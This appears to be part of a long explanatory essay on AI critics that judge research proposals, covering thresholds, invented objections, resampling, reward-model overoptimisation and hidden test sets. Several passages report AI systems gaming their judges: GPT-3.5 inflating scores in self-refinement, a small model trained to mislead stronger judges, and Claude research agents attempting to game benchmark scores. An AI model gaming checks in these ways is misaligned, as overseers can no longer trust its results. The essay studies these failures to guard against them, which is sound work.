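Sensitivity also changes how to interpret two of Ho and colleagues' other results. They compared Qwen3.5 models of different sizes under the standard prompt and noted that larger ones were more permissive. The smallest passed 69.0% of weak proposals, and one with 35 billion parameters passed 80.8%. But the larger model was a better critic with a more lenient threshold. It also passed 92.8% of strong proposals, compared with 71.8% for the smallest model, so its sensitivity was higher (0.59 against 0.08).

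They also tried ScholarEval, a system that looks up published research before scoring a proposal out of ten. With the pass mark at 8, it passed 65.7% of weak proposals and 73.3% of strong ones, which gave it a higher macro F1 score than either prompt on the same proposals. However, using the standard prompt on a random two-thirds of those proposals and the aggressive prompt on the rest would, on average, pass about 65% of the weak ones and 75% of the strong ones. Looking up the literature had made the threshold more balanced but had not visibly improved the critic's ability to tell strong proposals from weak ones.

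Two models can differ in sensitivity and in threshold, and these differences call for different remedies. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) compares a Mistral model with a Llama model on trivia questions. The Mistral model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its threshold was more lenient. Its developers would need to adjust the threshold rather than train the model to discriminate better.

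### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10% of proposals are sound, a reader without a critic has to read ten on average to find a sound one. If the average critic filters the proposals first, the reader has to read about eight of those that pass under the standard prompt, or about six under the aggressive prompt. But the generator has to write about 28 proposals for each sound one that passes under the aggressive prompt, compared with 11 under the standard prompt.

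Losing some good ideas to keep out more bad ones often makes sense when proposals are easy to generate and experts have little time to review them. Leike worried more about accepting bad ideas than about losing good ones for this reason. A strict critic makes less sense if sound ideas are so rare that the generator may produce only one, or if the critic tends to fail the same kind of sound idea every time. An unusual proposal, for example, may leave more unexplained than a familiar one, and under the aggressive prompt anything unexplained was a reason to fail a proposal.

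Telling a critic to be "strict" or "rigorous" is a crude way to set its threshold, since the same instruction made GPT-5.4 useless but improved the balance of Claude's verdicts. One alternative is to have the critic give numerical scores to proposals whose quality people already know, then choose the pass mark from those scores. The pass mark can't be guessed in advance. ScholarEval passed every proposal at a pass mark of 5 or 6, and still passed more than 97% of the weak ones at 7.

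### Strictness can shift by accident

A developer who adds detail to a prompt to make it clearer may also raise the critic's threshold without intending to. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 ways of setting up an AI judge. The judges' accuracy on a question-and-answer benchmark varied little, from 92.7% to 98.3%, but longer and more detailed prompts almost always made them stricter. The rate of lenient verdicts was 81.3% with the basic prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

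Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the critic's strictness. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three openly available models on mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked correct, so every reported error was a false alarm. In some runs, the model had already checked and repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. The instructions and the solution under review were identical in every run.

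The earlier exchange reduced false alarms for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions, by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the models on solutions with known errors. They found that the thresholds had become more lenient, so the drop in false alarms did not by itself show that the critic had improved. They detected no change in sensitivity, though their test for sensitivity was only half as powerful.

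For one of the models, the earlier exchange had a larger effect than the strongest explicit instruction to be lenient, which is another reason to use a fresh session for each proposal. In a single long conversation, the critic may be more lenient with the tenth proposal than with the first, and the user could not tell this from the verdicts.

A critic may also search for flaws less thoroughly than it could, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the solution is sound.

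### Objections that the critic invents

Ho and colleagues required a detailed justification with every verdict, so under the aggressive prompt GPT-5.4 had to explain why each of 641 strong proposals deserved to fail. A model can argue against anything when prompted to, so a written objection is weak evidence of a flaw.

False objections are common even without a harsh prompt. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, with no earlier exchange and extended reasoning turned off, the three models reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of the correct solutions. The researchers checked 50 of these reports by hand, in case the annotators had missed real errors, and found that 82% were wrong.

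Early experiments showed that a model can do much worse when it acts on its own objections. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. On a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, while GPT-4's fell by only 2.5 points. The wrong options often seemed somewhat relevant to the question, and the request for a review may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards one of them.

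When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7%. The model could often improve a wrong answer, but it couldn't identify which answers needed improving. These models are long out of date, and the losses were already much smaller for GPT-4, so the figures don't show how a current model would perform. The same failure can still occur in any system that changes something in response to an objection without first checking whether the objection is true.

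A critic trained to find more flaws can still raise false objections. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. It caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented bugs and complained about trivia far more often. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

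McAleese and colleagues built an adjustable control for this trade-off. The system wrote up to 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code. A second model, trained to predict human ratings of critiques, scored each candidate, and the system added a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. It then chose the candidate with the highest total. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. Changing the bonus resembles moving a threshold that applies to individual objections rather than to the whole proposal.

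Training a critic and having humans check its claims can both improve the trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them, though asking for more objections doesn't. With a comparable amount of training, CriticGPT found more bugs than an ordinary ChatGPT model, and a larger share of its claims were true. Teams of a human and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, largely because the humans deleted some of its claims, though they seldom added any.

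### Checking the objections

The experience with CriticGPT suggests having a strict critic collect objections first and something else then remove the bad ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) automated the second step for mathematical proofs. Its critic, called a verifier, lists the defects in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors, and 0 if there is a fatal error.

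Shao and colleagues at first rewarded the verifier only for matching the scores of human experts. The verifier could therefore give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, they used critiques rated by human experts to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the alleged defects exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product of its score for accuracy and the meta-verifier's rating of its reasons, so inventing a defect lowered the reward even when the proof's score was right.

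The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores didn't change. The gain in critique quality is uncertain because the meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward. Some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Meta-verification also doesn't catch flaws that a critique misses. If a critique reports no defects, the meta-verifier's instructions are to treat the analysis of errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Shao and colleagues handled missed flaws separately by running the verifier many times on each proof. If enough critiques gave the lowest score and passed a majority vote of meta-verifiers, the proof got that score. If no valid defect turned up, it got a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts.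 This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in the researchers' spot checks. The procedure still can't find a flaw that every run of the verifier overlooks.

If the average critic under the aggressive prompt reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound, it passes 36 sound proposals and 179 unsound ones. It fails the other 64 sound and 721 unsound proposals. If a second step then checks the objections and rejects those against half of the failed sound proposals and a tenth of the failed unsound ones, 68 sound proposals and 251 unsound ones pass in total. The chance that a passed proposal is sound rises from 16.8% to 21.3%. Sensitivity rises from 0.49 to about 1.06 because the second step adds new information and doesn't just move the threshold.

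The unsound proposals return because a critic can fail them for bad reasons. Throwing out a bad objection does not supply a reason to accept the proposal. If the second step reinstated a quarter of the failed unsound proposals instead of a tenth, the chance of soundness would fall to 15.9%, lower than with no check. For a pass to be more trustworthy in this example, the check has to reinstate failed sound proposals at more than 2.3 times the rate of failed unsound ones.

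A simpler version needs no training, only a prompt that makes the critic check its own review. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a five-step prompt that researchers at Google used. The model writes a review covering only errors and possible improvements. It then criticises the review, checking every derivation and looking for claims it has made up. It revises the review, criticises it again, and writes a final version.

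Researchers tried the prompt on a cryptography paper that had announced a major result, a way to produce very short proofs that a computation is correct, with security based on a widely trusted assumption. The model's final review found that the paper's definition required a certain digest to be the same for every possible random choice, but the construction guaranteed this only with high probability. The security argument needed the stronger property, so an attacker could look for the rare exceptions and forge a proof of something false. Two outside cryptographers confirmed that the flaw was fatal, and the paper's authors agreed.

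This is an impressive find on real research, but it is a single success. Woodruff and colleagues warn that ordinary prompts often produce superficial reviews, but they don't report how an ordinary prompt did on this paper, so it is unclear how much the extra steps helped. The final review also contained some less relevant issues. In its commentary *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, the security company zkSecurity notes that the account doesn't make clear whether any of the other objections were false, and asks how reliable the method would be over a large sample of papers. zkSecurity also reports that in its own software audits, reviews of findings seem to work better when a different agent or model does them, though it doesn't know why.

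### How to rule on an objection

Someone with a list of objections can put four questions to each of them, starting with the cheapest to answer.

1. Is it specific? A usable objection identifies a step in the proposal and describes a case in which that step fails. If it would apply equally well to almost any proposal, the critic should supply such a case or withdraw it.
2. Is it true? The proposal has to contain what the objection attributes to it, and the failure has to follow. Critics sometimes misreport the text, so Shao and colleagues have the meta-verifier go back to the original proof before it considers the reasoning.
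3. Is it fatal? A flaw is fatal if the main conclusion depends on the faulty step. Otherwise it is a reason to correct the proposal or to claim less for it.
4. Can the proposer repair it? A repair has to remove the failure and keep the idea that made the proposal worth considering. The result is a new proposal, and the old verdict doesn't carry over to it.

The objection to the cryptography paper did well on all of these questions. It identified a definition and a construction that didn't match, and anyone with the right training could compare them. It was fatal because the proof of the main theorem relied on the missing property. The authors did not know how to repair the flaw, so they withdrew the main claim and kept other parts of the work. By contrast, ChatGPT's objection that the SmartVault might use "strategic deception" fails the first question until somebody specifies which part of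 which proposal the deception would defeat.

The third question needs particular care, because a critic may find a serious flaw and still pass the proposal. One weak proposal in Ho and colleagues' benchmark was for a speech-processing model meant to be more accurate and use fewer computing resources. GPT-5.4 flagged the plan's lack of any measure of computing resources as an important omission but still passed the proposal. The researchers suggest that familiar datasets and good comparisons may outweigh a gap in the test of the central claim when a critic judges a proposal. Judging each objection separately guards against this, because a plan's other strengths can't show that a model uses fewer resources if the plan never measures them.

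Some objections will remain undecided, and recording them as open is better than forcing a verdict. The next reader can then see where to look, and sometimes which experiment would settle the objection.

If an AI model judges the objections, its threshold matters too. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives a judge the alleged problem, its location in the reviewed paper and an explanation, and asks whether it is a true problem or a false alarm. In the prompt, the user attributes the objection to a colleague and asks the judge to be careful, so as not to get the reviewed paper's authors into trouble by mistake. That wording probably discourages the judge from upholding doubtful objections, while a warning about missing flaws would probably have the opposite effect.

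Researchers can test the judge by giving it a mixture of objections that people have confirmed and objections they know to be false, then counting how many of each it upholds. Those two rates give the judge's sensitivity and threshold, just as pass rates do for the critic. The false objections should include genuine mistakes by a model, because a judge may easily dismiss a crude invented objection and still uphold a plausible mistake that it would have made itself.

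## Revising and selecting proposals without fitting them to the critic

If an objection holds up, people can ask the generator for another proposal, ask for a large batch and keep the one the critic rates highest, or have the generator rewrite the proposal until the critic stops objecting. All three methods can produce a better proposal, but they can also produce one that satisfies the critic without being any sounder, and people can't tell which has happened from the critic's verdict.

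### Trying again until something passes

A critic's *precision* is the share of the proposals it passes that are sound, which is 16.7% in the running example. It stays the same if the generator writes a new proposal after every rejection and stops at the first pass:

P(sound | first pass on attempt k) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

where s is the share of proposals that are sound, a is the probability that a sound proposal passes, and b is the probability that an unsound one passes. The number of attempts, k, doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so more attempts make a pass more likely but not more trustworthy.

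Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit in programming, using software tests instead of a critic. They had models write many solutions to short problems, then ran a much larger set of tests on the solutions that passed the standard ones. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Those models are old, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any critic that sometimes accepts unsound work. It does not apply to a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof.

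Precision across a set of problems can fall as the number of attempts grows. Stroebl and colleagues found that models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the answers that passed later came mostly from hard problems, where a passing answer was more likely to be wrong.

For example, take 50 easy problems, where half of the proposals are sound, and 50 hard ones, where only 1% are. Suppose a good critic passes 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. With one attempt per problem, about 27 problems get a passing proposal, and 86% of those proposals are sound. With up to ten attempts, 73 problems get a passing proposal, and 70% of those are sound. With unlimited attempts, every problem gets one, but only 55% are sound.

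The number of attempts is therefore worth reporting. If you don't know how hard a problem is, a run of rejections suggests that it is hard. In this example, a proposal that passes on the first attempt has an 86% chance of being sound, and one that passes on the eleventh has a 17% chance.

The number of attempts worth making also depends on how much harm accepting an unsound proposal would do. If accepting a sound proposal gains 1 and accepting an unsound one loses c, accepting a proposal that passes is worthwhile on average only if the precision is above c / (1 + c). When the loss is four times the gain, the precision has to be above 80%. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

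### Keeping the highest score

Suppose a critic gives each proposal a number, and

score = worth + error

where worth is how good the proposal really is. If worth and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected worth of a proposal with a known score:

expected worth = average worth + (score − average score) × Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(error))

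Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If worth and the errors have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a proposal that scores 2 points above average has an expected worth 1 point above average. If the errors have three times the variance of worth, the same proposal has an expected worth only half a point above average.

Picking the proposal with the highest score still helps in this model. A larger batch widens the gap between the winner's score and its worth, but it also raises the winner's expected worth.

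The outcome can be very different if the critic occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 contains something that makes the critic add 10 points, regardless of the proposal's worth. The table gives the expected results of keeping the highest-scoring proposal when worth and ordinary errors each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Proposals in the batch | Top score, ordinary errors | Worth of the top scorer, ordinary errors | Worth of the top scorer, with rare 10-point errors |
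|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A batch of ten will almost never include a proposal with the 10-point error. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and such a proposal nearly always wins despite being no better than a typical one. The winner from a batch of 1,000 is therefore worth slightly less, on average, than the winner from a batch of ten.

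A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore, as with the sizes of earthquakes. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one is huge, not because both are fairly large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this to selection. They proved that if errors are independent of worth and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected worth of the proposals that reach it falls back to the average for all proposals, so the benefit of selection disappears. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and worth has no upper limit, expected worth grows without limit.

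Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is reassuring about those two models, but the favourable result also requires errors in the scores to be independent of the answers' worth, which the researchers think is probably untrue in practice.

They note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic outcome. One way to apply this is to treat all scores above some limit as equally good and choose at random among the proposals with those scores. With a limit of 3 points in the 1,000-proposal example, about 17 ordinary proposals and one with the 10-point error would qualify. A random choice among them has an expected worth of about 1.7, compared with 1.0 for the top scorer.

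### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of stronger selection in experiments with GPT-3 models, which are now mainly of historical interest. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then had a language model write n answers, kept the one that an imitator scored highest, and looked up its true score. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

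true score = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator normally writes. It is 1.2 for the best of 10 answers, 1.9 for the best of 100 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the imitator. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on batches of up to 60,000.

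Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain this fall, because with such errors, expected worth always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or some other form of Goodhart's law applied.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that the gain achievable with a judge trained on M comparisons grows roughly as the square root of log M, however hard one selects. The right amount of selection, measured by d², grows as log M. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons would therefore double the useful amount of selection and raise the achievable gain by about 41%, if all the comparisons were relevant to the problem at hand. This relationship closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

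Nobody can use the formula to decide how many ELK proposals to generate, because M is unknown for a chatbot prompted to criticise research. The formula does suggest that collecting more human judgements is a slow way to make selecting from many proposals safe.

### Rewriting in answer to objections

Resampling and keeping the highest-scoring proposal only selects among proposals the generator would have written anyway. Giving the generator the critic's objections also reveals what the critic checks for. The generator can use this information to fix the flaw or to revise the proposal so that the critic misses it.

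*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the second outcome in an early experiment with college application essays. One OpenAI model acted as both author and judge. The judge scored an essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Both roles used a rubric written by people. Human annotators with a background in the humanities later graded each version by the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

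GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. The human scores for development of ideas, detail and style levelled off or declined. With GPT-4, the model's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how large it is today.

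Pan and colleagues varied how much of the conversation the author and the judge saw, showing each either one or three previous rounds. The judge's scores differed from human scores by a statistically significant amount only when the author and judge saw the same history, and the gap was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The experiment used only 23 starting essays, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that different histories remove the problem. But the results support using a fresh session to judge each revision, even if the critic that suggests the changes stays in the conversation.

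Revision can be worthwhile even when it hides some flaws from the critic. In the running example, repeated critique leaves 100 sound proposals and 270 with flaws the critic can't detect, so 27% are sound. Suppose the generator rewrites the 630 proposals whose flaws the critic detects.

- If it truly repairs 126 of them and merely hides the flaw in another 126, 226 of the 622 survivors are sound, or 36%.
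- If it repairs 63 and hides the flaw in 315, 163 of the 748 survivors are sound, or 22%.

The share of sound proposals among those that pass goes up if there is at least one real repair for every 2.7 hidden flaws. The number of unsound proposals that pass goes up in both cases, from 270 to 396 or 585. To tell whether a rewrite repaired a flaw or hid it, someone can work through what the new version would do in the situation where the old one failed. It isn't enough that the critic no longer objects, because both kinds of rewrite have that result.

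### Training a generator on the critic's verdicts

Developers can also build the critic's preferences into the generator by training it to write proposals that an AI judge scores highly. In current work on this approach, *IdeaReward* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that score research ideas, along with training data and trained models. Training pushes the generator toward the judge's preferences far more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, because the generator learns from thousands of verdicts.

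Training a model against a critic can improve its proposals. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each research goal, the judge had a list of ten requirements that another model had extracted from a published paper, while the model being trained saw only the goal. In a study that took 225 hours of expert time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

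The judge's feedback could improve the generator because the judge had information the generator lacked. An open problem such as ELK has no published solution to extract the requirements from. The experts judged written plans, so their preference is evidence that the plans looked sounder to specialists, not that the experiments would have worked.

Even in this favourable case, the generator began to fit its plans to the judge. Early in the project the plans grew much longer, which gave them more chances to satisfy a requirement and matched the judge's bias toward long answers. Goel and colleagues then set a strict length limit on the final plan but let the model reason at any length before writing it.

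In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator when an AI judge decided that its idea matched the central method of a real paper on the same question. Some outputs earned the reward by being very long or vague, and others earned it without containing a real idea. The researchers tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge and finally used several AI agents that debate each case. On 177 cases labelled by experts, the judge's precision rose from 0.85 to 1.00.

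The judge's perfect precision was measured on the same 177 cases that had guided the choice of judge. When someone tries many judges and keeps the one that scores best, that score may be partly luck, so the judge's precision is probably lower on new cases. The generator also keeps changing during training and may come to write proposals unlike any of the 177.

A more capable judge is not a complete defence either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict were much better for training than judges that don't. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce answers that misled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A generator can mislead a critic that is more capable overall because it needs to find only one weakness, and training gives it many attempts.

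*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own verdicts, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. This raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 31.0% to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on the method, while training on the true answers raised it to 53.3%. A larger Gemma model that criticised and revised its answers over several turns reached 52.8%, almost the 53.6% it achieved with true answers. Self-critique can therefore work almost as well as an answer key when the model is a good enough critic, at least on puzzles where every statement is easy to check. On other reasoning tests, the gains were modest and there were occasional losses.

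Even a perfect judge would not solve every problem with this kind of training. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used results from real experiments as the reward. Reinforcement learning improved the generator's average idea but not its best one, because the generator converged on simple ideas that worked reliably. This is a serious drawback for open problems, where one excellent proposal is worth more than many decent ones. A search that kept and varied the best ideas did better, and within ten rounds it found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method.

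### Keeping a test that the generator never sees

The usual protection is to split the tests into two sets. The generator can use one set to improve its proposals, while the other stays hidden until the end. If the proposals have really improved, they should do better on both.

Two studies from Anthropic show how important it is to keep the second part hidden. The earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine Claude agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

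The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test data into validation data, which researchers use to choose among methods, so they tried two of the agents' ideas on different datasets. The best idea worked on both mathematics and computer code, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one top idea in Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

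Some agents also tried to game their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics and coding data, some high-scoring methods relied on accidental patterns and still did well on separate test problems of a different difficulty. A hidden test does little to catch such methods if it contains the same accidental patterns as the visible one.

The later study, by Chen and colleagues, restricted the agents' access to test data more tightly. Teams of five Claude agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team worked for up to 48 hours and could see its scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was their geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents knew a further benchmark existed but not which one it was, and the operating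 system blocked them from reading its data. They also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its results.

Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect visible score. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then applied one leading method for each kind to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also ran Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour and an AI judge scores the conversations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

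Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so it was no longer a clean test of that method, as they acknowledge. Petri remained a clean test because they had not used it to select anything. In a separate trial, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri score nearly to that of the released model. That result is weaker evidence than the Petri audit in the main study, because the agent was optimising the Petri score.

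Hidden tests guard against overestimating progress from visible scores, as another experiment shows. When a team of agents could see only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks, the changes were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three other teams each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into harmful answers. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average their winners gained almost nothing on the others.

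Moving from the middle to the top of the visible ranking may also add little. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four places in the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. The results for prompt injection were similar, although the winner was slightly ahead. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour.

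### A reserved test for a written proposal

Someone revising an ELK proposal can do the same with test cases. Before the first revision, they could collect ten situations where a proposal might fail, give six to the generator and its critic, and keep four back. Suppose one of the six involves a thief who tampers with one camera, and the generator responds by adding a second camera. A reserved case in which a simulation has replaced every sensor would show that the revision did not fix the underlying problem. They could also keep a critic from another model family out of the revisions and use it as a further check.

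The reserved cases are useful only while nobody adapts to them. If the proposal fails one and the generator sees why, that case is no longer reserved, and a later pass needs new cases. Even if the generator sees nothing, a person who tests twenty finished proposals on the same four cases and keeps the best is again picking a top score. Choosing the proposal before testing it on the reserved cases avoids this.

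A reserved test is still a proxy, and the writers of its hidden cases may overlook the same danger as the writers of the visible ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models proposed the methods and another Claude model ran and judged the Petri audits, so a shared error could affect both the methods and the audits. The hidden benchmark for power seeking used different games from the same collection as a visible benchmark. All of the tests measured misbehaviour in experiments, not in use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that benchmarks can't score.

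Side effects can also go undetected. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet the reported methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, and the samples were so small that the check could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

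### Signs that proposals are fitting the critic

Several things can alert people before they open the reserved test:

- The critic in the conversation rates a revision much higher than a fresh session does. Pan and colleagues saw this gap with GPT-3.5, and anyone can check for it at almost no cost.
- Proposals get longer, or vaguer, as their scores rise. Both happened when generators trained against AI judges.
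- An objection disappears although the step it attacked is unchanged.
- One proposal scores far above all the others. It may be excellent, but this is also how a rare, enormous error would look, so it deserves a closer reading than the runner-up.
- The winner's score drops when the critic scores it again. Some of the original score was then luck, which matters more the larger the batch. Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 methods will look better than it is for this reason.
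- Someone finds an attempt to game the score. Monitoring by Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, none of which became a reported result. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a low count from a more determined generator would be less reassuring.

Growing complexity is a weak sign that methods are improving. In Chen and colleagues' study, complexity and scores rose together, but mostly because both increased over time. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones had little or no advantage and sometimes did worse.

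If these signs appear, another round of revision with the same critic is likely to make the problem worse. It is better to go back to the last version whose improvements a person can explain, and to test that version on new cases.

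## Checking the critic against facts outside the model

A critic in a fresh session, or from another model family, still relies on a model's judgement. An *outside check* is a test whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as an experiment, a program run or a proof that software has verified. It can replace the critic when one is available. Otherwise, people can use outside facts to measure how often the critic is wrong on similar problems.

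### One generator, two kinds of checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati compared self-critique with an outside check on the same problems, using the same generator. The generator was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores are out of date, but the comparison separates the effect of the verdicts from that of the criticisms.

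GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld was the same puzzle with obscure names for the actions.

In one arm, GPT-4 judged its own answer and tried again after seeing its criticism, for up to 15 rounds. In the other arm, a simple program judged the answers. The program was sound, meaning it never accepted a wrong answer, and it also never rejected a right one. The researchers varied how much the program's feedback revealed. In a final version, they gave no feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

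| Problem | Single attempt | Self-critique | Program, verdict only | Program, first error named | Program, question repeated without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four problems, mainly because the critic rejected correct answers. In a separate test, GPT-4 passed 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so a pass was, if anything, slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. In its criticisms, GPT-4 often mentioned connections that weren't in the network. After rejecting a correct answer, it often produced a worse one.

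The content of the criticism mattered surprisingly little. In graph colouring, GPT-4 did about as well when told only that its answer was wrong as when told where the error was. Repeating the question without feedback worked just as well, and listing every error lowered the score to 34%. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Blocksworld is an exception, which they discuss only briefly. Naming the first error there raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% from repetition, so accurate criticism can help a great deal on some problems.

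Newer models are much better at criticising plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% without any outside check. With a sound validator in place of the critic, the score was 91.5%. The prompt told the model to look up the conditions each action requires, check that they hold, and write down the resulting state before moving to the next action, which is roughly what a validator program does. On a version with more blocks, these instructions raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%, while a general request to reason through the plan raised it only to 57.5%. In most of its remaining mistakes, the critic accepted an incorrect plan.

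Newer models also need less correction. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. On an easier collection that includes Mystery Blocksworld, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average score of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash.

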